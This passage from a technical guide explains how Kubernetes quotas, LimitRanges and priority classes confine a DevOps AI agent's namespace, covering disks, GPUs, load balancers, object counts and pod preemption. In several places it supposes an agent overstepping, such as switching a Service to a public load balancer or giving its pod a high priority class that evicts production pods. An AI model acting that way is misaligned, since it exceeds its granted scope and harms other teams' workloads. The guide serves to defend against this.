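  conditions:
  - type: Unused
    status: "True"
    reason: NoPodsUsingPVC
    lastTransitionTime: "2026-11-02T09:14:00Z"
```

The status becomes `True` when the last unfinished pod that refers to the claim is gone, and returns to `False` when another pod refers to it, so the time of the last change shows how long the disk has been idle. Kubernetes' *KEP-5541* (2026), the design proposal for the feature, leaves deletion to the administrator. An unused claim counts toward the quota like any other.

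A cleanup script that relies on the `Unused` condition can miss some disks. After an upgrade, a claim doesn't have the condition until the controller has processed it, so the script should also list claims without it. The recorded idle time can be too short, but never too long, which is the safer error for a script that deletes data. For example, a disk abandoned two years before the upgrade would look recently abandoned. A pod that has never been scheduled to a node also counts as using its volumes, so one broken Deployment can keep an idle disk off the list indefinitely. The condition doesn't record which pod last used the disk, so somebody still has to find out whether the data matters.

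Whether deleting a claim also deletes its disk depends on the StorageClass's reclaim policy. Under `Delete`, the default, the disk is deleted with the claim. Under `Retain`, the disk stays but no longer counts toward the quota, which tracks claims rather than disks. An agent that creates and deletes a 200 GiB claim every day would leave 6,000 GiB of disks after 30 days, while the recorded use returned to zero each time. The administrator should cap every class with the `Retain` policy at zero in the agent's namespace.

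### Local disk space

Pods also use disk space on the node they run on, which Kubernetes calls local ephemeral storage. It includes container logs, temporary files and scratch volumes. Unlike the CPU and memory entries, `requests.ephemeral-storage` and `limits.ephemeral-storage` don't require pods to declare an amount. Kubernetes admits a pod that declares none and doesn't count its usage toward the quota.

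Twenty pods that declare no ephemeral storage count as zero against a cap of 50 GiB. Each can keep writing until its node runs short of disk space. Kubernetes then starts evicting pods from that node, possibly including another team's. Lowering the cap to zero makes things worse, because the API server would then refuse only the pods that declare an amount.

A LimitRange with a default request and limit for ephemeral storage fixes this by giving every container an amount that counts toward the quota. Kubernetes then evicts any pod that exceeds its own limit. The limit needs to leave room for logs, which also count toward it. Otherwise, an agent that turns on detailed logging to find a fault may get the faulty pod evicted before it can read the logs.

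A pod can also mount a directory from its node as a `hostPath` volume. The quota's volume and ephemeral-storage entries don't count what the pod writes there. The built-in Pod Security admission plugin rejects these volumes if the administrator sets the namespace to the `baseline` level or stricter.

### GPUs under two systems

A pod can fill the disk without declaring any disk space, but it normally gets no GPU unless it requests one. A cap of zero can therefore keep the agent from getting GPUs, provided it covers every name under which the agent can request them. There can be several names because Kubernetes has two systems for devices. The cap doesn't keep the agent's pods that don't request GPUs off expensive GPU machines.

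The older system treats a GPU as an extended resource. A device plugin, a vendor's program that runs on each node, reports how many GPUs the node has, and a pod requests them by resource name, as in `example.com/gpu: 1`. Kubernetes doesn't allow extended resources to be overcommitted, so a quota accepts them only with the `requests.` prefix, as in `requests.example.com/gpu: 4`.

In Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), the newer system, a driver publishes a list of each node's devices and their properties. An administrator defines a DeviceClass, a cluster-scoped object that selects some of these devices, and a user creates a ResourceClaim for one or more devices of that class. The quota entry for a class called `examplegpu` is `examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices`.

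The two systems now overlap, because an administrator can give a DeviceClass an extended resource name, a feature Kubernetes declared stable in v1.37. A pod that requests `example.com/gpu` may then receive a GPU through DRA without a ResourceClaim in its manifest. This lets companies move to DRA gradually, even one node at a time. Each class also has an automatic name, here `deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/examplegpu`, which pods can request in the same way.

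To keep the totals consistent, Kubernetes counts one GPU under several names. Kubernetes' *KEP-5004* (2025), the design proposal for this feature, works through an example with five GPUs, shown here with the class name `examplegpu`:

| How the pod gets its GPU | `requests.example.com/gpu` | `requests.deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/examplegpu` | `examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices` |
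|---|---|---|---|
| Requests `example.com/gpu`, served by a device plugin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests `example.com/gpu`, served by DRA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests the automatic name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses a ResourceClaim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses a ResourceClaim made from a template | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **4** |

If the cap is 4 under each name, the namespace can still have four GPUs from DRA, even though each one is counted three times.

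The accounting that the proposal replaced gave separate totals of 2, 1 and 4 for the same five GPUs. A cap on `requests.example.com/gpu` alone would have left three of the five uncapped. On a cluster without the new feature, each system therefore needs its own cap.

### Making a cap of zero hold

The single GPU line in the `agent-dev` quota is enough only if the cluster has one kind of GPU and counts it in the new way. A DeviceClass without an extended resource name has no connection to that line. A safer set of entries is:

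```yaml
    requests.example.com/gpu: "0"
    requests.deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/examplegpu: "0"
    examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices: "0"
    count/resourceclaims.resource.k8s.io: "0"
```

The two `requests.` entries matter because, when DRA serves a pod that has no ResourceClaim of its own, the scheduler creates one only after it has found a suitable node. If the quota covered only ResourceClaims, the API server could admit the pod and later reject the scheduler's ResourceClaim. The pod would stay pending, and an autoscaler might already have ordered a GPU machine for it. With a `requests.` entry of zero, the API server rejects the pod itself.

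The last entry caps the number of ResourceClaims. Setting it to zero also blocks device classes that the administrator adds later, which the entries for `examplegpu` would not cover. This blocks all other DRA devices too, such as special network cards, so it suits a namespace that needs no DRA devices.

A quota on the number of ResourceClaims is a poor way to limit GPUs unless it is set to zero. In v1.31, Kubernetes allowed up to 32 allocated devices in one ResourceClaim, so a quota of four ResourceClaims could allow 128 devices. An administrator who wants to allow four GPUs should cap the number of devices instead.

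If the cluster also has GPUs from another vendor, they have their own extended resource name and need their own zero.

### Load balancers and node ports

By default, a Service's address works only inside the cluster. If the manifest sets the Service's type to `LoadBalancer`, the cloud provider creates a load balancer, often with a public address, and usually bills for it until somebody deletes the Service. An agent that can't reach its web service from outside the cluster may well try this, because it means changing only one line.

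With the quota entry `services.loadbalancers: "0"`, the API server refuses to create a Service of type `LoadBalancer` or to change an existing Service to that type, because either would raise the total from zero to one.

A Service of type `NodePort` instead opens a port on every node. The provider doesn't charge for the port itself, but people often put a load balancer or a public address in front of it. The whole cluster shares one range of these ports, 2,768 by default. The entry `services.nodeports` counts each port separately, so a Service with three ports normally counts as three.

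Kubernetes also counts the node ports that a `LoadBalancer` Service uses, so `services.nodeports: "0"` would stop most load balancers as well. The agent's quota should still include the load balancer entry alongside it, because a manifest can turn off a load balancer's node ports by setting `allocateLoadBalancerNodePorts` to `false`.

The two Service entries together don't cover every load balancer. An Ingress is an object that routes web traffic to Services, and on some clouds a controller creates a separate load balancer for it. The Service entries don't count that load balancer because it doesn't belong to a `LoadBalancer` Service. The entry `count/ingresses.networking.k8s.io: "0"` prevents this by blocking new Ingresses. If the cluster uses the newer Gateway objects, they need a count quota too.

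### Object counts and the cluster's database

The `count/` form works for almost any kind of object that belongs to a namespace. The administrator writes `count/`, the plural name and the API group, as in `count/jobs.batch` or `count/deployments.apps`. Objects in the core group have no suffix, as in `count/secrets`. The form also works for custom resources, which are object types that an administrator adds with a CustomResourceDefinition. For example, `count/widgets.example.com` limits the number of `widgets` objects in the group `example.com`. If a controller creates a cloud database for each such object, the entry limits the number of databases but not their size.

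Like `count/pods`, these entries mainly protect the API server's database, normally etcd, which serves the whole cluster. If one namespace fills it, no team can create or change anything. According to the Kubernetes documentation, too many Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys, can keep servers and controllers from starting, and a badly configured CronJob can cause a denial of service.

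A CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule. Suppose the agent creates a CronJob that runs every minute, and its task never finishes. The quota of 20 pods is full after 20 minutes, and the API server then rejects new pods. But it still accepts new Jobs, and by default a CronJob creates them even while earlier ones are unfinished, so the number of Jobs grows by 1,440 a day. Setting `count/jobs.batch: "30"` stops the growth after half an hour.

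An object-count quota that is too low can block routine updates. Kubernetes creates a new ReplicaSet whenever a Deployment's pod template changes, and by default it keeps ten old ones for rollbacks, so one Deployment can have eleven ReplicaSets. If the quota allows four, the first version and three updates fit, and the fourth update stalls. An agent that redeploys often will reach this point within an hour. The administrator can allow eleven ReplicaSets per Deployment or require a lower `revisionHistoryLimit` in the manifests.

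### Why a count does not limit bytes

A ConfigMap holds configuration data and can contain up to 1 MiB. A quota of `count/configmaps: "100"` therefore allows very different amounts of data:

| 100 ConfigMaps of | Total data |
|---|---|
| 1 KiB each | 100 KiB |
| 64 KiB each | 6.25 MiB |
| 1 MiB each | 100 MiB |

Updating objects also takes up database space, because the database keeps old versions until it compacts its history, which happens every five minutes by default. If an agent updates all 100 of its 1 MiB ConfigMaps once a minute, it writes another 500 MiB in those five minutes. The quota records no increase because the number of objects stays at 100.

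No quota entry caps bytes, but a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can cap the size of each object. The following rule allows at most eight entries of 8,192 characters in a ConfigMap:

```
!has(object.binaryData) && (!has(object.data) ||
  (size(object.data) <= 8 &&
   object.data.all(k, size(object.data[k]) <= 8192)))
```

For plain English text, that comes to 64 KiB of data per ConfigMap, or 6.25 MiB for a hundred ConfigMaps. Secrets and large custom resources need similar rules. The rule doesn't limit how often the agent rewrites an object, though each rewrite is now much smaller.

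### What no quota entry counts

In API aggregation, the main Kubernetes API server forwards requests for some APIs to separate servers. The ResourceQuota plugin doesn't count objects of these APIs, and Kubernetes leaves quota enforcement to those servers. An administrator who can't confirm that a server enforces a quota should not give the agent permission to create its objects.

Events, such as the one a controller records for a refused pod, don't count toward quotas either, because the quota code ignores them by default (pkg.go.dev, 2022). They still take up database space until Kubernetes deletes them, by default after an hour. An agent rarely needs permission to create events, but if it has it, the optional EventRateLimit admission plugin can limit how fast it creates them.

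Resource quotas also don't limit the number of processes in a pod. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up a node's process IDs while staying within its CPU and memory limits, and then nothing else on the node can start a process. The `podPidsLimit` setting on each node caps the number of process IDs each pod can use. In Kubernetes' example, a node with 262,144 process IDs and fewer than 250 pods can allow each pod 1,000. The setting applies to every pod on the node, so the agent can't change it through a manifest.

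Resource quotas have no entry for network traffic, although cloud providers commonly charge for data that leaves their network. A pod that sends 100 megabits per second transfers about 1.08 terabytes a day and may need only a fraction of a core. A NetworkPolicy, which lists the addresses that pods may connect to, can block most destinations but doesn't limit the amount sent to the permitted ones. Some network plugins accept a bandwidth limit as an annotation on the pod, but because the agent writes the manifest, an admission rule has to require the annotation and check its value. To monitor the bill, the administrator needs a spending alert from the cloud provider.

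A quota also doesn't limit the rate of API calls. Read requests never reach the quota plugin, so an agent can list every pod in its namespace in a tight loop. API Priority and Fairness, a separate part of the API server, handles this load. It sorts requests into priority levels, gives each level a share of the server's concurrent requests, and queues or rejects the excess. A rejected request gets HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". Kubernetes advises clients to wait as long as the response's `Retry-After` header specifies and to increase the delay after repeated failures.

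An administrator can use a FlowSchema, an object that assigns requests to a priority level, to give the agent's service account a small priority level of its own. If the agent gets stuck sending requests in a loop, it then slows down only itself. The priority level limits how many requests run at once but not how many the agent sends in a day, so an agent that restarts a Deployment every minute stays far below the limit.

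## LimitRange: default and maximum sizes for containers and volumes

A ResourceQuota caps a namespace's totals but not the size of any one container, and a quota on CPU or memory blocks containers that declare no size. A LimitRange covers both points. It fills in missing sizes and sets bounds for single containers, pods and volume claims. This one suits `agent-dev`:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: LimitRange
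metadata:
  name: agent-sizes
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  limits:
  - type: Container
    defaultRequest: {cpu: 250m, memory: 512Mi}
    default: {cpu: 500m, memory: 1Gi}
    min: {cpu: 50m, memory: 64Mi}
    max: {cpu: "2", memory: 8Gi}
    maxLimitRequestRatio: {cpu: "4"}
  - type: Pod
    max: {cpu: "4", memory: 16Gi}
  - type: PersistentVolumeClaim
    min: {storage: 10Gi}
    max: {storage: 50Gi}
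```

| Field | Effect | Object types |
|---|---|---|
| `defaultRequest` | Sets the request if the container has none | Container |
| `default` | Sets the limit if the container has none | Container |
| `min` | Smallest request allowed | Container, Pod, PersistentVolumeClaim |
| `max` | Largest limit allowed, or largest size for a volume claim | Container, Pod, PersistentVolumeClaim |
| `maxLimitRequestRatio` | Largest allowed value of limit divided by request | Container, Pod |

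For a pod, the bounds normally apply to the sum over its containers. The ratio limits how far a container can burst above what it reserves. According to Red Hat's *LimitRange [v1]*, an API reference, a resource with a ratio must have a request and a limit that are both above zero. With a ratio of 4, a container that requests 0.01 cores can have a limit of at most 0.04 cores, so the agent cannot reserve almost nothing and then use a whole machine.

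A 10 GiB minimum for storage claims helps with the small disks described earlier, where the provider bills at least 10 GiB for each 1 GiB claim. At most 20 claims then fit into the 200 GiB quota, and each claim's declared size matches its billed size. The maximum limits any single claim to a quarter of the quota. Both bounds also apply when the agent enlarges an existing claim.

If a Container entry has a `max` but no defaults, Kubernetes uses the maximum as both the default request and the default limit. In the third tutorial of the Kubernetes series that begins with *Configure Default Memory Requests and Limits for a Namespace*, the maximum is 1 GiB, so every container without a declared memory request or limit gets 1 GiB for both. If `agent-dev` had only the 2-core maximum, four containers without declared sizes would reserve all 8 cores.

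### Four containers, from manifest to final size

Kubernetes handles each resource separately, so a container that declares only CPU still gets the memory defaults. For CPU, the LimitRange above has these results:

| The container declares | Final request | Final limit | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | Admitted |
| A limit of 1 core | 1 | 1 | 1 | Admitted |
| A request of 0.2 cores | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Admitted |
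| A request of 0.5 and a limit of 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Admitted |

In the second row, the request comes from the container's own limit, not from `defaultRequest`. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* describes this copying as a fallback for when no default request applies, but the output in the first tutorial contradicts that. In a namespace with a default memory request of 256 MiB, a container that declares only a 1 GiB limit gets a 1 GiB request. An agent that adds a 1-core limit as a precaution therefore uses four times as much of the CPU request quota as one that declares nothing.

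A container that declares only a request can fail even though the request lies within the bounds. The Kubernetes documentation gives an example with a minimum of 100m, a maximum of 1 core, and 500m for both defaults. A pod in that namespace requests 700m and declares no limit. Kubernetes adds the default limit of 500m, which is now lower than the request, and refuses the pod:

```
Invalid value: "700m": must be less than or equal to cpu limit
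```

The API server rejects this pod with an error before the pod is created. The documentation says the pod will not be scheduled, which may mislead a reader into looking for the fault in the scheduler. The API server accepts the pod once its manifest sets both the request and the limit to 700m.

In `agent-dev`, any request above 0.5 cores without a limit fails the same way. Requests below 0.125 cores without a limit also fail, because the default limit of 0.5 is more than four times the request. Raising the default limit to 2 cores would fix the first problem but create a worse one, because the default request of 0.25 would give a ratio of 8 and Kubernetes would refuse every container that declares neither a request nor a limit. The simplest fix is to have the agent always declare both.

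If a container breaks one of the LimitRange's own bounds, the API server returns status 403 with a message like this:

```
pods "web-..." is forbidden: maximum cpu usage per Container is 2, but limit is 4
```

For a Deployment, the ReplicaSet controller receives this message, as it does quota refusals. The agent can find such errors in advance by doing a server-side dry run of a single pod made from the Deployment's template. Unlike a dry run of the Deployment, this puts a pod through admission, and the response includes the sizes that Kubernetes filled in.

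### Using the LimitRange and the quota together

With the defaults in place, the quota on `agent-dev` no longer rejects pods whose manifest has no `resources` block. The guide *Kubernetes ResourceQuota and LimitRange* recommends creating the LimitRange before the quota. If the quota is created first, running pods keep running, but the quota rejects replacement pods that don't declare a size.

Without a maximum container size, the agent could create one container that requests 8 cores with a limit of 16 and use up the whole CPU quota. With the maximum of 2 cores, no container can reserve more than a quarter of the CPU request quota. A LimitRange without a quota would limit cost even less, because it would allow any number of 2-core containers.

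For single-container pods at the default size, the quota allows:

| Quota entry | Per pod | Cap | Pods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `requests.cpu` | 0.25 | 8 | 32 |
| `limits.cpu` | 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| `requests.memory` | 0.5 GiB | 32 GiB | 64 |
| `limits.memory` | 1 GiB | 64 GiB | 64 |
| `pods` | 1 | 20 | **20** |

Pods with the default requests reach the limit of twenty pods first. Together they request 5 cores and 10 GiB, leaving 3 cores that no further pod can use. If the agent drops the `resources` block from its twelve-replica web Deployment, all twelve pods start, whereas only eight fitted at the original size. Each reserves a quarter of the CPU it did before, which may not be enough.

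If a webhook adds a logging container without a declared size to each pod, that container gets the defaults too, because Kubernetes reruns its built-in mutating plugins after a webhook changes a pod. Each pod then requests 0.5 cores with a limit of 1, so each of the two CPU caps allows at most 16 pods.

The default fields also accept `ephemeral-storage`, which closes the gap in the local disk quota described earlier.

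### Conflicting defaults and old pods

A namespace can have several LimitRanges, for example if an administrator creates one and an installation package adds another. The minimum, maximum and ratio of each one apply, so a pod must meet the strictest. For defaults, however, the Kubernetes documentation says that the choice between LimitRanges is not deterministic. If one LimitRange has a default limit of 0.5 cores and the other a default of 1, a pod that requests 0.7 cores without a limit may be accepted on one attempt and rejected on the next. An agent could easily take this for a temporary fault and keep retrying.

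The administrator should put all entries into one LimitRange. Adding `count/limitranges: "1"` to the quota stops anyone from creating a second one by accident.

A new or edited LimitRange does not affect existing pods. Pods that started before the administrator created any limits may have no declared size. Such pods count toward `pods` but add nothing to the CPU and memory totals. Restarting their Deployments with `kubectl rollout restart` replaces them with pods that have the defaults.

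Lowering a maximum, like lowering a quota, may not cause trouble until much later. If the new maximum is 1 core, Kubernetes will reject the replacement for any web pod that has a limit of 2 cores.

Raising a default can seem to have no effect, because existing pods keep their old limits until somebody replaces them. Suppose a program keeps running out of memory at the default limit of 1 GiB, and the administrator raises the default to 2 GiB. When the program crashes, Kubernetes restarts its container inside the same pod, which doesn't go through admission again. The container keeps its 1 GiB limit and crashes again. An agent watching this might conclude that memory was not the problem.

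### Defaults that are too small

A default size is not tailored to any particular program, so it will be wrong for some programs. The resulting problems often look like faults in the program.

A CPU limit that is too low slows a program down. Linux normally enforces the limit in periods of 100 milliseconds, so a container with a limit of 0.5 cores gets 50 milliseconds of CPU time per period. A program with four busy threads uses that up in 12.5 milliseconds and is then paused for the remaining 87.5. If the program is busy only occasionally, its average CPU use can look low even when throttling makes users wait. Kubernetes never kills a container for using too much CPU, but a throttled program may answer its health check too late, and Kubernetes then restarts it as if it had hung.

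A memory limit that is too low gets processes killed. If the container's main process is among them, Kubernetes normally restarts the container and records the reason `OOMKilled`. The killed program cannot log an error first, so its log just stops. Files in a memory-backed scratch volume also count toward the limit, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so a program can reach it by writing temporary files.

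An agent that reads only logs and response times may blame the network or the latest release. Rolling back won't help if the old version gets the same default. Adding replicas may relieve a slow service but won't help a program that needs 1.5 GiB to start, and each new pod uses more of the quota. The defaults don't appear in the agent's manifest, because Kubernetes writes them into the pods and leaves the Deployment unchanged.

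The LimitRanger plugin lists the values it filled in under the pod's `kubernetes.io/limit-ranger` annotation. The administrator should let the agent read pods and LimitRanges in its namespace, and tell it to check this annotation and the reason for the last restart before it changes anything else. Access to the `metrics.k8s.io` API, which Kubernetes declared stable in v1.37, lets the agent compare current CPU and memory use with the limits. The same figures help the administrator choose better defaults.

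In version 1.37, the memory quality-of-service feature, now in beta and on by default, can slow a container down before it reaches its memory limit. The default settings are meant to avoid unexpected slowdowns after an upgrade, but if an administrator increases the throttling, programs will probably run slowly even though their CPU use looks normal.

### Resizing running pods

Since resizing became stable in v1.35, an agent that finds a program short of memory can raise the container's memory limit without replacing the pod. It does this through the `resize` subresource, a separate part of the pod API.

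According to the Kubernetes tutorials, a resize that would exceed the quota or break a LimitRange bound fails, and the pod keeps its previous size. For instance, twenty default pods leave 3 cores of `requests.cpu` unused, so the agent could raise the requests of only twelve of them from 0.25 to 0.5 cores.

The LimitRange checks the resulting size, so it can reject a reduction. If a pod has a 4-core limit from before the administrator set the 2-core maximum, the agent can't reduce that limit to 3 cores, because 3 is still above the maximum.

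A resize that passes both checks may still have to wait for room on the pod's node. Kubernetes retries waiting resizes in order of PriorityClass, then quality-of-service class, then waiting time (Kubernetes, 2025). An alpha feature in v1.37 can also evict lower-priority pods to make room.

Shrinking pods to free up quota carries some risk. Kubernetes 1.35 began allowing users to lower the memory limit of a running container, but the node applies the new limit only if the container is currently using less memory than that. This check is best-effort, so a program may still be killed if its memory use rises between the check and the change.

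A resize also lasts only as long as the pod. Its replacement starts at the old size, and the fault returns, unless the Deployment's template also has the new size. An administrator who wants every size change to go through the template should leave `pods/resize` out of the agent's Role, since RBAC treats it separately from `pods`.

Kubernetes may soon also allow regular containers to be added to a running pod and removed from it. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 15, 2026* (2026) describes an alpha feature, `DynamicContainers`, that does this. An administrator who wants to try it should first test whether the LimitRange and the quota apply to the added containers.

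### Requests and limits for a whole pod

A manifest can also set one request and one limit for a whole pod, in `spec.resources`. The containers share these totals, so one can use CPU that another leaves idle. This feature, called pod-level resources, has been in beta and on by default since v1.34. Its design proposal, *KEP-2837* (2024), lists v1.37 as the stable release. However, the v1.37 announcement doesn't include it among the stable features, and Fairwinds' *kubernetes 1.37 is here pod rightsizing dra and gang scheduling* says it stayed in beta. Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026) reports that the project expects to declare it stable in v1.38.

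If a pod has pod-level values, the quota counts those instead of the sum over its containers. If the LimitRange had only a Container entry, the agent could create a pod with a pod-level request of 8 cores and a limit of 16, and leave its containers at the default size. Every container would be within the 2-core maximum, but the pod would use the whole CPU quota. The Pod entry in `agent-sizes` sets a maximum of 4 cores, and the proposal makes LimitRange checks of type Pod use the pod-level values, so Kubernetes refuses the pod.

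Container defaults can also break pods that use the feature properly. According to the proposal, Kubernetes still fills in container defaults when only the pod has declared values. Take a pod with a request of 1 core and a limit of 2, whose containers declare nothing:

| Containers | Sum of default requests | Result in `agent-dev` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | Admitted, but each container can use at most 0.5 cores |
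| 4 | 1 | Admitted, with the same restriction |
| 5 | 1.25 | Refused, because the containers request more than the pod |

In the first two cases, the default limits largely defeat the purpose of a shared budget. A pod-level limit below 0.5 cores would fail, because no container's limit may exceed the pod's.

The proposal recommends putting such pods in a namespace without container defaults, but there Kubernetes would again refuse an agent's manifests that declare no values. In `agent-dev`, it would be better for the agent to declare container values as well. Three containers could each request 0.25 cores with a limit of 1. Kubernetes permits these limits, which add up to 3 cores, because the pod-level limit still holds the containers to 2 in total. The proposal also includes plans for pod-level defaults, but the v1.36 documentation describes defaults only for containers.

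Pod-level values cover CPU, memory and huge pages (large blocks of memory), but not local disk space. A default `ephemeral-storage` limit therefore applies to each container separately, even when containers share a scratch volume. Last Week in Kubernetes Development reports that a sidecar's limit can then cap the whole pod. A proposal, KEP-6386, would add pod-level disk requests and limits, including the matching quota and LimitRange checks, with an alpha release planned for v1.38 and a stable release for v1.41.

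## Priority classes: which pods may displace others

Quotas and limit ranges cap what the agent can request. When the machines are full, each pod's priority determines whether it waits or takes another pod's place. An agent that stays within its quota can still displace another team's pod if it can give its own pod a high enough priority.

### From a class name to a number

A pod's priority is an integer, and a higher number means a more important pod. The manifest names a PriorityClass in the pod's `priorityClassName` field, and the Priority admission plugin looks up the class and writes its number into the pod. This class suits an agent:

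```yaml
apiVersion: scheduling.k8s.io/v1
kind: PriorityClass
metadata:
  name: agent-low
value: -1000
preemptionPolicy: Never
description: "For pods that DevOps agents create."
```

According to Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption*, an administrator can choose any value from −2,147,483,648 to 1,000,000,000. Kubernetes reserves higher numbers for two built-in classes, which keep essential components running:

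| Pod's class | Priority |
|---|---|
| `system-node-critical` | 2,000,001,000 |
| `system-cluster-critical` | 2,000,000,000 |
| Highest class an administrator can create | 1,000,000,000 |
| None, in a cluster without a default class | 0 |
| `agent-low` | −1,000 |

One class in the cluster can have `globalDefault: true`, which gives its priority value to new pods that don't specify a class. Existing pods keep their priority. Deleting a class doesn't change existing pods either, but the API server rejects new pods that specify it, so a Deployment may run normally for weeks and then fail to replace a lost pod.

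The default priority class applies to the whole cluster. Kubernetes has no per-namespace default, so the agent's manifests have to specify `agent-low` explicitly.

With `preemptionPolicy: Never`, a pod goes ahead of lower-priority pods in the scheduling queue but can't evict them. Higher-priority pods can still evict it. The negative priority value already prevents the pod from evicting any pod at zero or above, so `Never` matters mainly if the cluster has pods with even lower priorities, such as those of a second agent.

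Any account that can create pods can give them any priority class, including the two system classes, unless a quota or an admission rule prevents it. An agent whose pod has been pending for ten minutes may well add `priorityClassName: high-priority`, because this one-line change often gets the pod scheduled.

### How the scheduler makes room

Kubernetes' *KEP-5710* (2025), a design proposal that extends preemption to groups of pods, also sets out how it works for a single pod. Together with the documentation, it gives these steps:

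1. The scheduler takes pending pods in order of priority. If the first one fits nowhere and can't evict anything, the scheduler goes on to the next, so one large pod doesn't block the queue.
2. For a pod that fits nowhere, the scheduler simulates removing all lower-priority pods from a node. If the pod still wouldn't fit, it rules that node out.
3. Otherwise it puts back as many of the removed pods as it can. It starts with those protected by a disruption budget, then works down from the highest priority. The pods that no longer fit are the victims.
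4. It repeats this for other nodes and prefers the one whose victims have the lowest priority.
5. It records the chosen node in the pending pod's `nominatedNodeName` field and evicts the victims, which get their usual grace period to shut down.
6. Once the victims are gone, it places the pod. If another node has room sooner, the pod may go there, and if a pod of still higher priority arrives in the meantime, that pod may take the space.

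A disruption budget (PodDisruptionBudget) lets an application's owner limit how many of its pods may be down at once. The scheduler tries to respect this limit, but if it finds no other pods to evict, it evicts the protected ones.

A manifest can lengthen the default grace period of 30 seconds. If the agent sets `terminationGracePeriodSeconds: 3600`, a program that ignores the shutdown signal can hold its cores for an hour while a production pod waits for them. Low priority doesn't shorten that wait. The Kubernetes documentation suggests a grace period of zero or a few seconds for low-priority pods.

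### An agent within its quota evicts a production pod

Suppose a cluster has two nodes with 8 cores each for pods, and one core is free on each:

| Node | Pod | CPU request | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `checkout` | 4 | 1,000 |
| A | `search` | 3 | 500 |
| B | `payments` | 7 | 2,000 |

Both nodes have enough memory. The agent uses 4 of the 8 cores in its quota and has pods on other nodes, which are full of pods that nothing in this example can displace. It now creates a pod with a CPU request and limit of 2 cores each and the priority class `high-priority`, whose value is 1,000,000. The pod fits the quota and the LimitRange, so the API server admits it.

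No node has 2 free cores, so the scheduler looks for pods to evict. On node A, it simulates removing both pods and then putting `checkout` back, which brings the total with the agent's pod to 6 cores. Putting `search` back too would bring it to 9, too many for the node, so `search` would have to be evicted. On node B, `payments` would have to be evicted. The scheduler evicts `search` because it has a lower priority than `payments`.

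The Deployment behind `search` creates a replacement pod, but the pod needs 3 cores and node A now has only 2 free. The pod stays pending, and an autoscaler may request a new machine for it. The agent's quota still looks healthy, with 6 of 8 cores used.

A disruption budget delays the eviction of `search` here but doesn't prevent it. If the budget requires the one replica to stay available, the scheduler puts `search` back first, which leaves too little room for `checkout`. It therefore evicts `checkout`, even though `checkout` has the higher priority. The replacement for `checkout` needs 4 cores and node A has only 3 free. Only evicting `search` would make enough room, so the scheduler does that, in breach of the budget. Both programs are interrupted, whereas only one would have been without the budget.

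With `agent-low`, the result is different. The agent's pod finds no node with 2 free cores and can't evict anything, so it waits.

Suppose `search` is scaled to zero overnight and the agent's pod starts on node A. In the morning `search` is scaled back up and needs 3 cores, but only 2 are free. The scheduler evicts the agent's pod and places `search` after the grace period. The agent's Deployment creates a replacement, which stays pending until there is room.

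An agent needs to recognize when the scheduler has preempted a pod. Otherwise it may treat the preemption as a fault and try to repair it, for example by raising the pod's priority. Both the event on a preempted pod and the pod's `DisruptionTarget` condition, with the reason `PreemptionByScheduler`, identify the cause. Kubernetes soon deletes the pod, so usually only the event remains.

### The Grafana Labs outage

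Pod priorities can cause an outage even when no agent is involved and no one has chosen a high priority for the pods that displace others. Grafana Labs' *How a Production Outage Was Caused Using Kubernetes Pod Priorities* (2019) describes such an outage in the company's hosted monitoring service on 19 July 2019.

The service ran on Cortex, a system for storing measurements. Its Ingesters, the pods that hold recent data in memory, each requested 4 cores and 15 GB, a quarter of a machine. An upgrade needed one extra Ingester, and often no single machine had that much free. Grafana Labs planned to give Ingesters a high priority so that they could displace smaller pods, which would fit elsewhere.

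The company ran four priority classes, `critical`, `high`, `medium` and `low`, for about a week on an internal cluster without customer traffic, then added them to its clusters on 18 July. It made `medium` the global default. The production Ingesters did not yet have the `high` class, and they stayed at priority zero because a new default doesn't change existing pods.

The next day an engineer started a separate Cortex cluster for a large customer on the same Kubernetes cluster. Its configuration didn't set a priority class, so its pods got `medium`. There wasn't enough room, and one of the new Ingesters displaced a production Ingester. The production ReplicaSet created a replacement, which also got `medium` and displaced another production Ingester. This continued until the scheduler evicted all the original production Ingesters.

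An alert reached the engineer on call within 4 minutes. Finding the cause and adding machines took about 5 more, and the Ingesters took another 5 to recover. Meanwhile, a flood of retries from customers' servers had made the service's proxies run out of memory, which took about 10 more minutes to fix. The outage lasted 26 minutes. No data was lost, because the old Ingesters wrote their data to storage as they shut down, and customers' servers re-sent what had failed.

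Grafana Labs concluded that it should have given the production Ingesters high priority before introducing the default. It also began requiring a design document for cluster-wide configuration changes. Both seem right, and the first gives administrators a safe order to follow. They can assign classes to the production Deployments, let their pods restart, check the priority values on the running pods, and only then set a global default.

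A non-preempting default class would also have stopped the sequence of failures at the first step, because the new Ingesters would have waited for room. Kubernetes didn't declare that option stable until v1.24, years after the outage.

After such a change, an agent could start the same chain of evictions with an ordinary deployment. An 8-core cap would limit how much CPU its own pods could take, but not what the replacements for evicted production pods then displace.

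### Eviction by a node that is short of memory

When a node is running out of memory, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on each node, can also evict pods. It can do this even if no other pod is waiting to be scheduled. In choosing which pods to evict, it takes into account their actual memory use, which the scheduler ignores.

The kubelet ranks pods first by whether their use exceeds their request, then by priority, then by how far their use exceeds the request. Suppose three pods on a node each request 2 GiB:

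| Pod | Priority | Memory used | Order of eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | 500 | 3 GiB | First |
| `checkout` | 1,000 | 5 GiB | Second |
| Agent's pod | −1,000 | 1.5 GiB | Safe while it stays within its request |

The agent's pod has by far the lowest priority, but the kubelet evicts both production pods before it. If the agent's pod used 2.5 GiB, the kubelet would evict it first. The agent's low priority therefore protects production pods from memory pressure only if their memory requests match their actual use.

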